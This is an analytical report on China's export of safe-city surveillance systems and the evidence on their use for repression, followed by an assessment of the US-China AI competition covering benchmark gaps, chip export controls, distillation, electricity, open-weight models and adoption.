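A Chinese safe-city system often comes with a loan. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the Philippines in November 2018, the country's interior department agreed to buy a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. China Eximbank, a state bank, was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos, or 94% of the cost. The deal aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. President Rodrigo Duterte had gone to Beijing for loans in 2016, while waging a violent "war on drugs", according to PBS NewsHour's *Is this Chinese technology a Trojan horse for spreading authoritarianism*. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) found that such cheap loans often accompany Chinese sales pitches, and that countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not get the technology without them.

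The vendor then installs the cameras and connects them to a command centre. In the Philippines, the centre was meant to link the police, fire service, prisons and emergency line. One company usually supplies the central platform and others add parts, so it can be hard to tell who is responsible for what. In Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital, Huawei sold the government 335 cameras but says it did not supply the software that recognises faces and number plates, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep*.

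After the sale, the customer needs training, repairs and upgrades. Huawei sometimes sends its own engineers to work with governments that lack skilled staff. CSIS warns that customers may be unable to afford to replace the equipment.

Who can access the data depends on the contract, which outsiders can rarely read. The Philippine interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data. In Malta, the director of a similar project said that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support. In Mauritius, Huawei's contract required the police to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. If a Chinese company holds the data, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law lets the government demand it. Greitens found no systematic information on how many contracts protect against this, and noted that the US government had not said how often, if ever, it had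 seen anyone use a back door.

Sometimes the vendor wants the data for itself. The Chinese company CloudWalk made a face recognition deal with Zimbabwe, and Breaking Defense (2023) points out that training on African faces could make CloudWalk's software more accurate and easier to sell elsewhere.

### Nairobi, Ecuador and Kampala

Huawei claims that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe-city systems covered. The equipment was installed in Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014. CSIS checked the Kenyan police's figures and found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. These figures do not prove that the system failed, since people may report more crimes when they expect a response, but they are hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim.

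Ecuador's ECU-911, which opened in 2011, combines an emergency number with a national camera network. Huawei and CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned defence electronics company, supplied it. The Diplomat's *How China’s AI Technology Exports Are Seeding Surveillance Societies Globally* (2018) lists the system's purposes as reducing violence, watching for natural disasters and surveilling society. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the system had 4,300 cameras and more than 3,000 staff, and that the footage also went to a domestic intelligence agency with a record of intimidating opponents of Rafael Correa, president until 2017.

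Ecuador's homicide rate fell by more than half in ECU-911's first six years, to about 6 per 100,000 people. By 2023, as gangs fought over cocaine routes, the rate had risen above 40. The cameras were in place during both the fall and the rise, so they were probably not the main cause of either.

The clearest evidence of political use comes from Uganda. In 2015 President Yoweri Museveni accepted a small surveillance system from China, with 20 cameras at ten points in Kampala. The project record compares it to one that had helped the police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Three years later, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's leading opponent. At their request, Huawei engineers helped them use it to intercept his encrypted messages and track his location.

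The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story in 2019, found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China had approved this, or that anything particular to the company's equipment made it possible. Huawei denied the allegations. If the Journal was right, the police benefited mainly from having skilled engineers on site. But Uganda also bought a $126 million face recognition system from Huawei in 2019, and Quartz reported that police used it to look for people who had protested over Wine's arrest in November 2020. Museveni had been in power since 1986, so Huawei can hardly have made Uganda authoritarian.

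Huawei engineers gave similar help in Zambia, where security forces intercepted journalists' messages and arrested the journalists. President Edgar Lungu still lost the next election, in 2021.

Results elsewhere often disappoint even the buyers. Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, after which crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat. People he interviewed in the Philippines described the Chinese technology there as mostly "security theater".

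### Who buys Chinese systems

Feldstein's 2019 index found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, led by IBM with 11, Palantir with nine and Cisco with six. Many countries bought from both. Among advanced democracies, 51% used the technology, compared with 37% of the most closed autocracies. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) found it in 97 of 179 countries. Part of the increase comes from counting social media monitoring, but public face recognition also spread, from 64 countries to 78.

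The index records only whether a country has the technology. A government with one pilot project counts the same as one that watches its whole capital, and the index does not distinguish lawful uses from abuses. It also relies on public sources, so it may overcount companies that publicize their work, as Huawei does, and undercount those that don't.

CSIS counted 73 Huawei safe-city agreements in 52 countries, and found that 71% were in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, considers "partly free" or "not free". That figure is less striking given that Freedom House put about 56% of all countries in those two groups in 2019. The excess is almost entirely in the partly free group, which had 44% of the agreements but only about 30% of countries. Countries rated not free had 27% of the agreements, roughly their share of all countries.

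Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence on who buys from China in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's first index, then searched for foreign sales by every surveillance AI company they could identify. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. The researchers found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215.

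To check whether China simply sells autocracies more of everything, the economists compared the surveillance deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. American companies showed no significant bias either way.

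Beraja and colleagues also estimated that, in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made a purchase from China 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in the same year. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. Unrest did not have this effect in mature democracies, on purchases from American companies, or on imports of China's other advanced products. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches their finding that police in China buy more face recognition after unrest.

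China is far from the only supplier, though. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data had made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2, or about a quarter, were with Chinese companies.

### Does China push, or do buyers pull?

One explanation for these sales is that Beijing is deliberately spreading its way of governing. Testimony from CNAS (2023) describes the Chinese Communist Party as exporting a model through its companies' infrastructure, laws that other countries copy, and the bodies that set technical standards. The other explanation is that governments already want more control over criminals or their opponents, and China sells them the tools at a good price.

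China certainly makes some effort to spread its approach to security. It has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, and has built police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan, according to research summarised on the page for the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). In 2023 China and Vietnam agreed to cooperate on protecting "regime security", including against the kind of popular uprising that both governments blame on foreign influence.

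Venezuela may be the best example of a country learning from China. Its government worked with the Chinese company ZTE on a "fatherland card", which records people's voting, party membership, finances and medical history. "What we saw in China changed everything," said a Venezuelan adviser, who was later assaulted and accused of treason for objecting to the card.

But governments also buy surveillance technology without help from Beijing. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had supplied the system that replaced it, so in this case the demand came before the Chinese product. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* calls a 2025 leak of Chinese censorship files the first verifiable technical evidence of how China develops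 its internet controls, and says the leak also shows China exporting them.

Statistical studies have produced mixed results. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were both more likely to adopt Chinese systems, while the level of democracy made little difference. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Greitens (2025) reported newer work with Edward Goldring in which the best predictor of adoption was the level of a country's strategic partnership with China.

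*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects went mostly to larger and poorer countries, and to those already receiving Chinese aid. After allowing for such factors, autocracies were no more likely to get one than democracies. This seems to contradict the trade study, which found a bias towards autocracies and no link with aid. The results probably differ because Huawei's projects were mainly telecommunications networks, which every government wants, whereas face recognition especially appeals to governments that fear protests.

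Demand therefore seems to explain why a government buys surveillance technology at all, while price, loans and diplomacy help to explain why it buys from China. Greitens thinks Beijing will keep exporting the tools of authoritarianism where this makes the Party more secure, but does not need to impose a single model on other countries. A friendly government that stays in power probably serves Beijing's interests well enough.

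### Does the technology increase repression?

Carter and Carter come closest to measuring this. For each country that received a Huawei project, they estimated how much digital repression it would have had without the project, using trends in countries that received none. They compared these estimates with ratings by country experts for V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy.

In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring increased by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. There was no clear effect in democracies. Carter and Carter think this is because courts, journalists and voters can punish abuses. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei technology, prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 over a unit that had compiled confidential personal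 data, and the president disbanded the unit. Democracies with weaker safeguards were more likely to use Huawei's technology to monitor social media or shut down the internet.

The experts' ratings did not worsen after Chinese aid or arms deliveries, as we would expect if the experts simply assumed the worst when they saw a lot of Chinese activity in a country. General growth in internet access did not have the same effect either.

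Even so, the study does not isolate the effect of surveillance technology. Its data do not separate safe-city projects from ordinary telephone networks, and communications projects of all kinds made up 90% of the money. Carter and Carter also did not compare Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, whose networks might have had the same effect. They adjusted for protests, coup attempts and elections, but a ruler who has quietly decided on a crackdown might order new equipment and arrest more critics as part of the same plan.

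In the trade study, Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but they warn against treating the purchases as the cause. They found a similar, though less certain, decline where such governments had bought from American companies. Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

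*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on surveillance exports and protest, argues that scholars substantially overstate China's export of digital repression. It is reasonable to believe on present evidence that Chinese technology strengthens existing autocracies, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how much a safe city contributes.

### Face recognition standards at the United Nations

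Chinese companies have also tried to influence the rules for surveillance technology through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets standards for communications. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards there for face recognition and video monitoring. Under one draft, systems would store details such as a person's race and skin colour. Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology in the previous three years, and the ITU had approved about half.

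These ITU standards are recommendations that become compulsory only if a country writes them into law. They still matter commercially, because governments with few technical experts often adopt them as policy, and a company that helped to write a standard probably already has a product that meets it. A standard can also make a feature such as recording people's race look routine. However, a government only cares which standard a face recognition system meets if it already wants such a system.

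### American bans and American sales

The United States has restricted Chinese surveillance vendors. A 2018 law stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua, and later from hiring contractors that use it. An October 2019 blacklisting cut Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime off from American technology unless the seller had a licence. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving many new products from the camera makers in November 2022, and in October 2025 it voted to give itself the power to ban models it had already approved.

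These measures have mostly worked inside the United States, where Dahua sold its local subsidiary in 2024. Some allies followed. Britain and Australia began removing Chinese cameras from sensitive government sites, and Canada ordered Hikvision to close its business there in 2025.

The measures have hurt Chinese sales much less in the rest of the world. Hikvision and Dahua still had nearly 40% of the global camera market when Feldstein wrote in 2022, well over two years after the blacklisting. The pandemic had helped Dahua, which sold temperature scanners abroad. Hikvision's overseas revenue was still growing in 2024. SenseTime delayed its share sale in Hong Kong by a few weeks, then raised about $740 million without American investors. A country that buys cheap cameras with a Chinese loan has little reason to care about an American procurement rule unless somebody offers it a comparable alternative.

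American companies also sell surveillance technology to governments with poor human rights records. US prosecutors have accused Huawei of installing equipment that Iran used to identify and detain protesters in 2009, but few American companies have formally ruled out sales to repressive governments. Of the 23 American companies in the trade study, three had announced relevant bans. IBM refused to sell to certain kinds of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to any government.

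Feldstein notes that American and European vendors exported AI surveillance tools to China, and that some reached an organisation in Xinjiang. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American companies, including IBM, Dell and Cisco, had played a much larger part in building China's surveillance system than people had realised. The companies generally replied that they had obeyed the law, which may well be true. American law has restricted exports of police equipment such as handcuffs and fingerprinting kits to China since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but it does not cover most of the servers, storage and software that police there also use.

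## Who is ahead in AI, and by what measure?

In late 2026 the United States leads in general AI models, probably by six to nine months, and has far more of the computing power needed to train the next ones. China has much more electricity and the best open-weight models. Many people also think China is ahead in putting AI to use, but the evidence for that is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

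### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares US and Chinese models using ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adjusts for their difficulty. The research firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index that emphasizes coding and office tasks.

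The US government also tests Chinese models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 stood in July.

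Three reports extend the comparison to the autumn. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence study based on LiveBench, another collection of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI that covers hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the Artificial Analysis scores for late November.

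| When | What they compared | Chinese deficit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best models on the ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best models on Arena | 1,464 against 1,503, or 2.7% | Stanford HAI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on government tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on government tests | About 6 months | CAISI |
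| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis | About 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on a preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% | The Business Times |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis | 47 against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

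Kimi K3 caused most of the excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*

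But front-end coding was one of K3's best areas. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 notes that hardly any of them tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. K3 was also well behind at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers told models to attack a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

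Chinese models also tend to do better on tests whose questions are public than on private ones. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it matched one released eight months earlier. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

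The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. Suspicion is reasonable when a government grades its rival's products, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and a Norwegian researcher got roughly the same answer. The pattern also has exceptions, such as when GLM-5.2 beat OpenAI's two-month-old ChatGPT 5.5 on a new exam of office work that GLM-5.2 could not have trained for.

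### Why 3% and seven months can both be true

A tiny gap in test scores can correspond to a large gap in time when a test is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already get almost everything right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 96.0 on such a test and the best Chinese model scores 93.2. Suppose also that the top American score has been rising by 0.4 points a month, because few hard questions remain. The gap is 2.8 points, so the Americans passed the Chinese model's score seven months ago:

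2.8 ÷ 0.4 = 7

On a newer test, where top scores rise by 5 points a month, the same seven-month lag would appear as a 35-point gap, and either number would be accurate.

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 looks about equal to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a mathematics test but is far behind it on a programming test. On one set of school competition problems in mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

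Stanford's 2.7% gap is harder still to interpret, because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the models would be as good as before, but the percentage gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 39-point gap is more informative, because by the usual chess formula, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Rating points can also be converted into months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is a lag of about five months, which is close to the other estimates. Stanford HAI says the gap has "effectively closed", but by its own figures the gap was only 5 points in February 2025 and has grown since.

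Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on LiveBench in October and by much more on Artificial Analysis in November. The larger gap doesn't show that Chinese models got much worse in between, because the two tests are different, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the November comparison included a stronger American model, Claude Fable 5.2.

China's lag can also be measured in two ways. Most estimates look backwards, measuring how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's best one now. scaling01 also estimates how long China will take to match the best American model. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the general trend in Chinese models suggests 11 months, about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. The forward-looking number is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is more useful for judging how long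 an American lead will last.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February, about six weeks before the announcement. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so it is hard to say whether including unreleased models would widen or narrow the gap.

### Chips and export controls

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to Dan Wang, a Hoover Institution fellow writing in The Freedom Frequency. Wang gives no source for the number, so the true multiple could be closer to five or ten.

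 But nobody seriously disputes the direction, and Wang thinks the gap is growing.

American export controls are a large part of the reason. Companies need a licence to sell China AI chips above a set performance level, and other rules keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of Chinese factories. A Chinese developer who wants more compute can buy weaker American chips or Chinese ones, rent better chips abroad, or use smuggled ones. The controls work by making all these options slower, scarcer or more expensive than ordering from Nvidia.

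Chinese chips are still a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. On paper, one Nvidia chip can do as many calculations a second as about 17 to 25 of Huawei's. Nvidia's chip also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. Huawei could compensate by making many more chips, but the restrictions on chipmaking equipment make that difficult too.

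Renting chips was the easier way around US export controls. A data centre elsewhere in Asia could buy Nvidia's chips and let Chinese companies use them remotely. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on this practice. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models for lack of chips. Beijing has contributed to the shortage by restricting purchases of Nvidia chips to make companies buy Chinese ones.

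A shortage of compute limits the size of the next model and how many ideas researchers can try out. It also causes interruptions and slow service for customers at busy times, and leads Chinese developers to rely more on post-training to catch up.

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's progress raises questions about how useful the export controls are. The gap alone can't show how useful they are, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning methods. Chinese developers have therefore had to improve quickly just to stay the same number of months behind. The controls could be slowing them a lot even if the lag hardly changes.

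### Efficient training and distillation

Developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for the original GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-4's 126. American companies have also become more efficient. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 140. Efficiency helps developers with few chips stay competitive, but developers with many chips can use the same methods to train better models.

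Distillation saves effort in a different way. A developer opens accounts to use a rival's closed model, sends the model a huge number of questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the answers, which provide ready-made examples of how to fix a program or work through a proof.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account.

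These figures measure how much the companies allegedly took, not how much it helped them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Some other evidence comes from DeepSeek's V3 model, which repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, although it could have picked up some of that from ChatGPT text on the internet.

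Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, mainly helps developers stay close behind the leader. It can teach the new model what the other can already do, but the training still requires compute. It also requires access to the other model's answers. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if these defences work.

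Sometimes a developer that is behind needs only to learn that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had built it. But competitors could see from o1's success which approach to pursue, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Neither chip controls nor blocked accounts would have prevented competitors from learning this.

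### Electricity and researchers

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding generating capacity much faster. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts since 2020, and the United States about 200.

Qian thinks China's electricity advantage matters less than it seems. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and China has less electricity per person than the United States. Cheap power helps a company run inefficient chips, but it cannot replace chips the company does not have. The advantage would matter much more if China solved its chip shortage, especially as American voters are turning against new data centres.

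On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

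The Next Web (2026) reports a figure from the Stanford index that looks much worse for the United States, an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the country. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one is about people who had already arrived and this one is about new arrivals. The United States can keep nearly all the AI talent it has and still run short of replacements later. For the next year or two, the people already there probably matter more.

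### Who has the best open-weight models?

China leads most clearly in open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of them in late November 2026, though American developers are catching up among smaller models. Open-weight models as a group are fairly close to closed ones. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests.

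Many customers will accept a model that is a few months old if it is cheap and they can run it themselves. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. This ranking leaves out customers who go directly to Anthropic. Worries about data security have also limited the use of Chinese models in American banks and other regulated businesses.

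US policy gave Chinese developers some help. On 12 June the Trump administration banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but foreign companies had seen that they could lose access to an American model overnight, which cannot happen with a model they have already downloaded.

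Chinese models' price advantage is less reliable, because they often use many more tokens to reach an answer. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of V4's output, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. But in one study, a DeepSeek model needed 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for essentially the same result. On a software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 cost more than its American competitors despite its lower price per token.

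### Who uses AI more?

Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government wants them to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls these "other axes of progress". In testimony to Congress, Chan cited the government's "AI Plus" initiative as an example. Models that are several months old may be good enough for that purpose.

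Some people go further and say that China is already winning at adoption. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, said in October 2026 that it was many steps ahead. A Foreign Affairs essay published in November argues the opposite. According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that carried a version in Russian, the essay's main point is that AI spreads through software that organisations already have, and that American organisations have much more of it:

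- American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones.
- The American market for business software is about ten times as large.
- About 95% of American doctors use electronic health records, while many Chinese hospitals, especially rural ones, still keep paper files.

Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek found they had no system for collecting the data it needed. Many other institutions bought a stand-alone machine with DeepSeek installed and never connected it to their other software, a problem also seen in Chinese smart cities. An announcement that a hospital or police force has adopted DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that anyone there relies on it.

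The essay is persuasive about offices and hospitals, but most of its figures measure how ready a country is to adopt AI rather than how much AI it uses. Some are old, such as its international cloud ranking from 2022 and its comparison of joint research by companies and universities, which ends in 2019. It also has less coverage of factories, where China's case is strongest. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, although many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need little AI.

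Driverless taxis allow a more direct comparison, because they clearly depend on AI and companies count the rides. Stanford HAI reports that China's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025. The American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week that year, a rate of more than 23 million a year. The figures cover only one company from each country and measure slightly different things, but they do not suggest that the United States is far behind even in putting AI into machines.

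## Is it really a race?

Some parts of the AI competition between the United States and China resemble a race, but most of it does not. A race requires four things:

- Both sides pursue the same goal.
- There is a finish line, so everyone can tell when somebody has won.
- Running faster widens the lead.
- The winner keeps the prize.

### What does China want?

Both governments want to be first in AI. China's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the White House wants "global dominance". They cannot both succeed, but the ranking can always change, so China could be first at the end of 2030 and second by the following summer.

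China's more recent plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the cabinet issued the *Opinions of the State Council* on "Artificial Intelligence+", or AI+, an initiative to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. The targets are for adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Transformer points out that the text does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China can also meet the 90% target whether or not the United States reaches that level first.

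The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. But the plan only encourages the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so it may sound less momentous to Chinese readers.

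The forum post concludes that the planners probably don't understand how important AGI would be. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter, takes the brief, careful wording as a sign that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term uses, and notes that much of the plan repeats AI+ almost word for word. On either reading, the planners do not seem to be in a hurry to build AGI.

Beijing has become more ambitious about AI in general. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, according to a New York Times article summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr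 in September 2026. But the article also described Xi as putting factories, hospitals and classrooms ahead of AGI.

China could have a secret AGI programme, but such a programme would need an enormous number of chips, and Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise compute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They also reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. AI has improved greatly since then, so some of them may have changed their minds.

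Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have voiced similar ambitions. Their companies have much less money to spend on it than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world.

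The American government is not clearly pursuing AGI either, since Trump's advisers have mostly defined winning as having the most users. AGI is therefore a shared goal of some companies in both countries more than of the two governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies.

China's goal could change quickly. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win a race to AGI, wrote in 2024 about what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for one. His worry is reasonable, but he also concedes that China had not yet mobilised.

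### Where is the finish line?

The White House's AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object that AI has no such endpoint, so both countries will keep adding military and commercial capabilities. They think the only way to win for good would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if American officials have this in mind, they should say so and let the public debate it.

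In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, describes separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology other countries use, and AI in physical machines. Kahl considers "asymmetric" bipolarity the most plausible outcome, with each country ahead in different areas. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, writes in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean.

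A contest without a clear finish line can still have one milestone that matters more than the rest. The best candidate is probably the point at which AI can do AI research without people, because progress after that might be much faster. This point could be hard to identify, since a company might reach it gradually and not want to announce it. But the first developer to get there could still gain a lasting advantage.

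### Does running faster widen the lead?

Arbel and Tokson's most original argument is that a leader in AI helps its rivals advance. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

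Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's release of o1, from which DeepSeek learned that reasoning models worked. They think the release also changed the competition. Much of the American lead had rested on access to chips, data and capital. After o1, better algorithms mattered more, and Chinese laboratories could make their own discoveries instead of following.

Spying could spread knowledge even faster, because private companies keep their AI models in networked data centres, which are easier to break into than a classified weapons laboratory. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable.

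The examples show that leaks help followers keep up, but the leader can still gain by speeding up. Suppose a follower needs six months to copy anything the leader does. If the leader doubles its pace, the follower will double its pace too, six months later. It will still be six months behind, but the gap between what the two models can do will be twice as large.

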